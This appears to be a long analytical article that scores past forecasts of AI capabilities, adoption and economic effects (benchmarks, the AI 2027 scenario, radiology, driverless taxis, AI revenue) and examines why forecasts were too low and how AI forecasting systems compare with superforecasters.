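| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

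The respondents' median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Their median was seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI describes the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but it later revised the result up from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the median was nearly 13 points too low.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low, and those made afterwards were slightly too high on average. The overall median was right partly because it combined the two groups.

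Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, with a low of 70% for Cybench and a high of 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That's close to ideal, but only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

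The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Many respondents didn't expect AI to give much help to non-experts trying to build CBRN weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

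On average, the group forecast benchmark results well over a single year, but its members already followed AI closely and expected it to improve quickly. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, evidently because one year was too short for that disagreement to affect accuracy much.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026 and 2030

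Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with results up to October 2026. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most panellists expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, so AI had nearly matched his 2030 forecast about a year after he made it.

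He expected 32% by the end of 2026, which is strange because the AI Digest's respondents had expected 40% a year earlier. Different starting points may explain some of the gap. The AI Digest told its respondents that OpenAI had reported 24% for o3, but o3's highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was about 19%.

Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, was too low. He forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but he puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for GPT-5.2 at about that time. On a test with 15 problems, those two scores differ by only three problems, eight correct answers versus five.

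He did better on the 80% time horizon. He had forecast six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly five to nine, while most panellists expected about three. In October he considered his forecast on track.

Scoring forecasts of AI benchmark results before their deadlines can reveal underestimates but miss overestimates. Suppose one panellist expects AI to reach 60% on a benchmark by 2030 and another expects 100%. If AI reaches 94% in 2026, we know then that the first panellist's forecast was too low. But if progress is slow, nobody can say in 2026 that the second panellist's forecast was too high, because AI still has four years to catch up.

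This means that Todd's list probably has too few of the forecasts that will turn out too high. Even so, the results for 2026 are already well above what most panellists expected. Todd also chose which forecasts to write about, in an article that argues almost everyone underestimated AI, although he includes himself.

### Progress compared with AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The scenario gives dates and numbers for many of the steps, so people can compare its pace with that of actual progress.

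The scenario uses 2027, its authors' single most likely year, but their medians were later, so it is not their central forecast, although readers often treat it as one. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten article by one of the co-authors, suggests thinking of it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. If that is right, progress somewhat slower than the scenario would match what its authors expected.

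The AI Futures Project measures progress against its AI 2027 scenario by comparing how far each quantity has moved with how far the scenario said it would move. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts overall progress on such measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places 21 months after its publication would occur after about 32 months. The automation of AI research would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than occurring within 2027.

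The 65% depends on how one averages the results. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, so the group first averaged within each category and then across categories. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. For METR's time horizon, progress was at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the group's original graph had an error and didn't match its model.

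In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may come from a change of method, because the update no longer counted the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow result on SWE-bench Verified, or the predictions about computing power for late 2025.

The scenario's descriptions of events have a mixed record. It correctly described coding agents becoming useful to programmers before other kinds of agent caught on. But it described China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there's no sign that this has happened. Its authors expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 they thought the lead was two months at most.

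Then METR published its November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, by this estimate, AI's contribution to AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario. Within nine months, the group's comparisons had gone from showing progress clearly behind the scenario to showing it ahead, although the latest comparison uses only one measure at one company.

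Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are reacting too quickly to METR's estimate. He had published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with it. He thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. He also points out that faster AI research at Anthropic doesn't show whether AI will soon match top experts in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect. If he's right, the scenario's next steps could fall behind schedule even though this one came early.

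The best-known claim in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is that AI will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* leaves that claim unresolved. It found strong coding agents but no demonstration of AI doing research on its own from start to finish.

### The missed forecast in mathematics

The largest known error concerns famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving one, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median date was about 2054, according to Todd. Researchers' forecasts seem to have moved later during a year in which AI was getting much better at mathematics, though the two surveys' answers may have been combined in different ways.

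In September 2026, less than two years after the second survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

A median of 2054 allows some chance of an early solution, so how surprised should the researchers have been? Someone who saw a 50% chance of a solution within 30 years, and the same chance every year, would have put it at about 2.3% a year, or about 4% by September 2026. Someone who expected slow progress at first would have given a lower probability.

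LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Spread evenly over a little more than five years, that is also only about 4% for the first year, and OpenAI published its solution about a year after they answered. The LEAP question was easier to satisfy too, because substantial help was enough. Their forecast was better mainly because they put more of the probability in this decade.

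Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He mentions one person who did expect rapid progress, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose July 2025 forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but plenty of people make bold predictions about AI, and some will be right by chance.

In 2016 the median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of being able to come up with and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within ten years, and a 50% chance by 2066. The median researcher also gave AI a 50% chance of winning the Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates, by 2051. In 2023 Levermore counted both forecasts in the researchers' favour because AI had done neither. The theorem forecast would probably count against them if it were scored today.

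### How many separate tests there have been

These records contain dozens of forecasts, but far fewer independent ones. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest's survey are quite strongly correlated across models, perhaps because the benchmarks all partly measure the same general ability. For example, a model that is good at research engineering is usually good at mathematics and using a computer.

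By a standard formula, the average of *n* errors with equal variance and pairwise correlation *r* is as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent errors. The tournament's four AI questions would be equivalent to 1.2 independent tests if the correlation were 0.8, and to 2.1 if it were 0.3. Nobody knows the true correlation, and it may differ from the correlation between the scores. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench in the same year, so their errors can't all have come from misjudging the overall pace of progress.

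Only two sets of forecasts have been checked against outcomes after close to three years or longer. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the number of tasks that AI would master in five and a half years. Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI over less than three years. But the tournament's resolved AI questions that drew attention were about language and mathematics, while the 2016 survey also covered robots and games, where researchers were too optimistic. On text and code alone, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were too pessimistic as well.

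Physical tasks would test forecasts better than more outcomes in mathematics or coding, which would mostly repeat what recent ones have shown. The 2016 researchers gave an even chance that a robot could fold laundry as well as a person by about 2022, but robots could not do so by then. The 2023 respondents forecast that robots would be able to wire a house by 2040. If robots can do it by 2030, forecasters will have underestimated progress in robotics as well as in language models.

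## How accurate have forecasts of AI's use and economic effects been?

Forecasters mostly underestimated how good AI would become at language, code and mathematics. They have both overestimated and underestimated how much people would use it. Some wrongly expected AI to replace radiologists and drivers within a few years, while others expected AI companies to earn about half of what they did.

### Radiologists and drivers

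Both of Hinton's deadlines for AI to outdo radiologists, 2021 and 2026, have passed, and the US has more radiologists than when he made his forecast. The American College of Radiology reports that their number grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that training places rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. Radiologists' pay averaged $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

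These figures suggest that following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have done a lot of harm. In 2024 the US had 5,630 radiologists in training, roughly one for every seven in practice. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, there would have been almost none in training. The figures don't show that AI increased the demand for radiologists, because the US population grew and aged over the same period, and the number of radiologists per 100,000 people barely changed (11.1 in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022).

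In 2025 Hinton said that he had meant only analysing images, which would make his forecast one about capability. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* agrees that he wasn't wrong about the technology. It cites more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. These products are good evidence that AI is useful in radiology, but weaker evidence for Hinton's forecast that it would do better than radiologists, because a product can be useful without outperforming them.

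The best data on how radiologists use AI come from the UK, where every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three-quarters of departments use AI, and over half use it to help interpret scans. Of those that do, nearly three-quarters say it has had no effect on their workload. The college estimates that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. The college represents radiologists, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but the £362 million that hospitals spent in 2025 on outside help with reading scans also suggests a shortage.

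In September 2016, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer similarly forecast that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and all of them within ten, according to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016). Lyft also promised in slides that it would provide a billion autonomous rides a year by 2025.

Ten years later, driverless taxis are in service, but still on a small scale. Waymo, the largest American operator, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, its record for the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that pace it would provide about 18 million rides a year there,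 less than 2% of Lyft's billion rides. Even if the national total were three times as high, it would be under 6%. LEAP's median expert expects driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, nine years after Zimmer expected them to provide most of Lyft's.

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a well-known sceptic, published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He thinks many readers found them very pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they held up well but that events moved slightly more slowly overall than he expected. He argues that people go wrong by assuming that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

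### Why use can lag behind capability

An AI system that reads scans well may not save a hospital any money. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the AI missed a tumour. As long as the hospital still has to pay a radiologist to read the scan, the software is an extra cost.

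Radiologists also check findings against patients' histories, advise other doctors and carry out some procedures. Suppose reading scans takes up 40% of a radiologist's week and AI halves that time. This frees a fifth of her week, so she can do 25% more work. If the Royal College's estimate is right, UK radiologists would have to do 47% more work to make up for their missing colleagues (1 / 0.68 = 1.47). Under these assumptions, hospitals could adopt the AI everywhere and still want to hire more radiologists.

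How much work AI saves doctors also depends on how they share the task. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 81% of UK cancer centres use AI to plan radiotherapy, and 76% of those say it reduces their workload. The AI outlines the tumour and nearby organs, and an oncologist checks the result, which is presumably quicker than drawing the outlines by hand. But a radiologist who gets an AI's opinion on a scan still has to look at the whole scan.

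Reorganising work takes time that busy departments may not have. Only 11% of UK radiology departments use AI to draft reports, although this is the use most likely to reduce their workload (24% of the departments that do it say it does). Staff have to choose the software, connect it to the hospital's systems and check its output for mistakes, and the departments with the worst staff shortages probably have the least time for this.

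Driverless taxis need physical equipment and people to look after it. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked many junctions. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person, and Waymo's staff couldn't answer all the requests promptly. Brooks also describes Waymo paying gig workers around $20 to close doors that passengers left open. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, so the company needs more cars for a given number of rides.

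AI use can spread much faster when professionals can start on their own and stay responsible for the results. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 81% of US physicians said they use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. Many use it for tasks like writing up notes.

### What company leaders said in 2025

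In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In March Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both as misses. The website logs the "loudest" public predictions about AI and grades them once they are settled. By September 2026 it had logged 11 predictions and graded five. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other two misses were Hinton's forecast and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

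Todd judges company leaders much less harshly and thinks they were only a little too optimistic. By his account, someone who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

Both verdicts could be fair. Suppose the head of an AI company predicts that five things will happen within six months, and all five happen after a year. The ledger would record five misses, whereas Todd would say that her forecasts were six months early. The misses should matter to a firm deciding whether to hire programmers next month, but a university planning a degree course for 2031 can mostly ignore a six-month delay.

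The choice of forecasts also affects the result. The most prominent predictions tend to be extreme, and people who expect fast progress predict the earliest dates, so their mistakes show up first. The ledger lists a forecast by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that human-level AI is about a decade away, which can't be counted as a success for years. Todd looks only at the past 18 months, when AI was improving unusually fast. Including Hinton's and Zimmer's forecasts would have made his verdict harsher.

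The grades also depend on the rule for settling each forecast. The ledger graded Hinton on whether AI had displaced radiologists, although he spoke of AI doing better than them. Altman's forecast and Amodei's remark about unemployment were only about what *might* happen. In his forecast about code, Amodei didn't make clear whether he meant code at his own company or everywhere. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a lenient judge might say that he was early by about a year, and a strict one that he was wrong.

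Five settled forecasts are too few to say much about AI forecasts in general. A forecaster who is right half the time would have about a 19% chance of getting at most one of five right, even if the outcomes were independent.

### Revenue and working hours

The 421 AI Digest readers' benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, but their revenue forecast was much too low. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

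Part of the error came from old data. The survey gave the current figure as $4.7 billion, but its number for OpenAI was from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old starting point accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

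Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's forecast may instead have been too high. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. Their revenue grew from about $30 billion to $100 billion in roughly seven months, doubling about every four months, and it would have to keep growing at nearly that pace until December to reach his forecast.

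LEAP's forecast of AI-assisted work hours was also too low. Most panellists expected AI to assist about 4% of US work hours at the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the result was 5.7%. But the panellists had started from the 2% baseline rather than the revised 4%, so they expected the share to double. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, the share grew by only about two-fifths, and the panellists overestimated its growth.

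Outdated starting figures contributed to both errors, and they are harder to avoid when forecasting AI use than when forecasting benchmark scores. A new model's test scores often come out on the day of its release, while researchers have to survey workers to find out how much they use AI. Epoch AI suggests that the AI Digest's respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

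The same respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Some of those who forecast more than 5% thought that job losses would alarm people.

### Output and employment

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Todd, who agreed with them, wrote in October 2026 that no such effects had appeared. In November, Chicago Booth Review described AI as changing work without eliminating whole occupations, even though people have adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet.

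Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. But companies may prefer blaming AI to admitting that they hired too many people, and a few thousand jobs are a tiny share of a US workforce of more than 160 million.

Forecasters deserve only modest credit for this success, because "no large change" is usually a safe forecast about a national economy over a year or two. Their success also doesn't prove wrong those who expect large effects later, such as Amodei, whose warning about unemployment covers the years up to 2030.

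The economic effects have been hard to see partly because AI revenue and use are small relative to the whole economy. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion the US economy produces each year, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. If AI assists 5.7% of work hours and saves a quarter of the time in those hours, it frees about 1.4% of all working time. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which economists would struggle to separate from the economy's normal fluctuations. At LEAP's median forecast of 18% of work hours in 2030, saving a quarter of the time would free 4.5% of all working time. For AI to cause much faster growth than that, people would have to use it for far more of their work or save much more time when they use it.

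## Why were capability forecasts too low, and whose deserve more weight?

Todd says his forecasts of AI's abilities were too low because he treated equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress and expected a recent burst of progress to fade. Forecasters may also have missed changes in methods and investment. Or they may look worse at forecasting than they are, because people build benchmarks mainly in areas where they expect AI to improve.

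### Straight lines and S-curves

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A straight-line forecast instead assumes a constant pace, so if the best score rises from 2% to 10% in one year, it gives 18% the next year and 26% the year after.

For such a curve, it's better to assume that the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by the same number every year, which is steady growth in the log-odds. The rise from 2% to 10% took the odds from 2/98 (0.020) to 10/90 (0.111), a 5.4-fold increase. Another year of the same growth gives odds of 0.60, or a score of 38%, and the year after that gives odds of 3.3, or 77%.

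| Rule | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| Constant log-odds growth | 2% | 10% | 38% | 77% |
| Constant log-odds growth, if the first score had been 4% | 4% | 10% | 23% | 44% |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this rule in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the formula log(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D) to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Although the formula doesn't include dates, the estimated capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, so under the formula the log-odds of their scores on a given benchmark rise fairly steadily too.

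The rule would have worked well on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 2% around the start of 2025 to 41% at the end of the year. Extending that growth to September 2026 gives about 70% if the score rises linearly and 91% if its log-odds rise linearly. The actual score was 94%.

The rule works less well at both ends of the scale. At the low end, a score of 2% on a 50-question benchmark is a single correct answer, and one more would have lowered the forecast for the third year from 77% to 44%. At the top, mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%, so a forecast that assumes a ceiling of 100% may predict scores that no model can reach. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves that level off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

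Todd's mistake can't explain every low forecast, because an S-curve is nearly straight between about 30% and 70%. The best score on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench started 2025 at 35% and finished the year 20 points above the AI Digest readers' median forecast, so most of that error must have had another cause.

### Expecting a slowdown

Some of LEAP's forecasts were below even a straight-line projection. In late 2025, when the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) was 7%, the median expert expected 14% in 2026. Extending that growth to the end of 2030 gives 43% if the score rises in a straight line and 81% if its log-odds grow at a constant rate. The median expert expected 33%, so the experts evidently thought progress would slow after the first year.

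The panel's spring 2026 forecasts of time horizons show the same pattern. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That matches a doubling every seven months, the pace before 2024. But METR had found signs that the horizon was doubling about every four months, which would give 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, though even the slower trend would reach it by September 2027.

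Expecting an unusual run to end is often sensible. A footballer who scores twice as many goals as usual one season has probably been lucky, and will probably score fewer the next. Statisticians call this return towards the average "mean reversion".

Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. On this index, that would be 11.5 points a year. If the faster pace lasts, such a forecast is 3.5 points too low after one year and 17.5 too low after five, which is more than a year of progress at that pace.

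His caution was reasonable at the time, because the faster trend had lasted less than a year and short speed-ups can easily be false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting speed-ups on simulated data that had none, it produced a false positive 38% of the time on average. By spring 2026 the faster trend had lasted two years, and there was much less reason to expect the old pace to return.

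Progress could still level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that it will, unless there is another breakthrough as important as the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the paper, an S-curve fitted past progress much better than an exponential curve did. But the comparison judged the curves on the same data used to fit them, so it doesn't show which curve predicts better.

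*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, points out that the start of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Until growth begins to slow, the data can't show when it will stop. A five-year forecast should therefore include some chance of a plateau. LEAP's median expert went further and gave at least even odds that progress would be slower than the old trend.

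### New methods and more money

Forecasters could also have gone wrong by not anticipating reasoning models. Ho and colleagues tested how much this mattered by extending the capability trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning model came out. The extended trend was only slightly too low over the following year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted results that hadn't been used to fit them. On three of four measures of capability, the best curve had a separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. A forecast that missed this change would be much further off after five years than after one.

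Forecasters can expect more inventions without guessing what the next one will be. Past progress depended on breakthroughs too, so forecasters who extend a long-run trend are already assuming that breakthroughs will continue at roughly the old rate. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters can't use a trend to predict a breakthrough or plateau that changes the rate.

Investment in computing power matters about as much as better algorithms. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Ho and colleagues estimate that growth of that size adds 0.23 to 0.30 units of capability a year, and that better algorithms add about 0.3. Together, these roughly match the 0.55 units they observed. Someone who expected computing power to stop growing would therefore have forecast about half as much progress.

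That split is very uncertain, because the estimate is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, and algorithms could have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units. It's also unclear how many forecasters made this mistake, though some of LEAP's panellists thought the data-centre boom was a bubble.

### Questions about the fastest-moving areas

The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up mainly cover mathematics and programming. AI companies have worked especially hard on these subjects, partly because it's easier to train models by rewarding correct answers when a computer can check them. Epoch AI found no speed-up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

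Researchers also have little reason to build a benchmark they expect every model to fail for ten years. This biases the record of past forecasts. Suppose AI progresses faster than expected in three fields and slower than expected in three others. If only the first three have popular benchmarks, forecasters will seem to have underestimated AI progress in general.

In the 2016 ESPAI survey, which also covered robots and games, researchers didn't underestimate AI overall. The choice of questions can also make forecasts look too high. For example, AI Forecast Ledger picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and most of those it has graded were too high.

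The forecasters who underestimated FrontierMath knew which benchmark they were forecasting and could have guessed that companies would train models to solve hard mathematics problems, so the choice of questions doesn't excuse their error. It is, however, a reason not to assume that forecasts about robots or hospitals are too low by a similar amount.

### Who forecasts best?

Todd thinks that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the AI results that occurred.

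It's hard to tell how much of this is skill. When AI progresses faster than almost everyone forecast, the people with the highest forecasts look best, whether they understood the technology or were just enthusiastic. The tournament's experts expected too much from climate technology. A period of slower AI progress than expected would be a better test of forecasting skill.

The groups may also be more similar than Todd's ranking suggests. *Introducing LEAP* reported few differences between experts and superforecasters, and no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. Company staff may know about unreleased models, but their forecasts didn't stand out. By spring 2026, the date by which superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier than the experts' date.

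Extending simple trends has worked at least as well as most people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in the 2022 tournament, which covered many subjects, didn't clearly beat a rule that extended the current trend. Extending trends has since worked well for AI too. Ho and colleagues' trend from late 2025 implies a 50% time horizon of roughly 27 to 39 hours by November 2026, depending on the starting value. By then, models could finish some tasks that take a person about a working week.

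Trends are much less helpful for forecasting politics and culture. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo described the world five years later. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write out their reasoning and develop into agents, and that AI assistants would be important by 2026. But he also expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological camps, neither of which happened.

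For capabilities with several years of data, the trend is probably the best starting point, and experts can then judge whether the investment and methods behind it are likely to last. Superforecasters should have a greater advantage on questions about elections, laws or international agreements, which are closer to those they built their reputation on.

### From short questions to longer ones

Five-year forecasts would be easier to judge if people who forecast well over one year also did well over five. The 2022 tournament is little help here, because participants' accuracy on questions resolved by mid-2025 had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including extinction from AI. The most accurate quarter's views about 2100 weren't noticeably different from everyone else's.

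This shows only that a planner can't use short-term scores to choose between the optimists and pessimists. It doesn't show that forecasting skill disappears over longer periods, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The tournament's scores are also noisy, which would hide a weak relationship.

Reading the question carefully and avoiding overconfidence should help a forecaster at any horizon. But she can often forecast one year ahead by extending a trend she doesn't understand, while a five-year forecast requires her to judge whether the trend will last. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) similarly argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

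When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare forecasters' short-term accuracy with their accuracy over five to eight years.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. A typical one is a language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, break the question into parts and combine several estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. Another system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three estimates could be wrong, but a human team would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

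ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are about data such as share prices and interest rates, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so it found no clear difference but didn't show that the two are equally good.

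*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, although they usually discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the difference in questions becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

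Some superforecasters doubted the benchmark even before the result. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat them on it by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that some superforecasters thought an early win would mean little, because with so many systems entering, one might win by luck.

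Another concern is that AI systems may rely on other people's forecasts. For questions taken from prediction markets, the benchmark shows participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that copying this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time.

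The comparison is still fair because the superforecasters saw the prices too. But anyone who wants a five-year forecast of AI has a problem, because most of those questions have no well-informed market to consult.

The forecasting site Metaculus gives professional forecasters and bots the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that these professionals aren't Good Judgment's own superforecasters, who work in teams.

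Bots also did better than expected in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In July, forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning. A bot was in first place by 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), and AI systems finished first and second in September. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

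These contests mostly test forecasts over weeks or months. No AI system has a five-year record, and good results on elections or interest rates may not carry over to forecasts about AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in September.

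AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's article, they did significantly worse on these forecasts than on ordinary questions. The specialists he spoke to thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is also using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one move and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real election.

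### Should planners adjust forecasts upward?

There is a good case for adjusting some forecasts upward. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in language and mathematics in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts still assumed a slowdown. Todd says that he had corrected both his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

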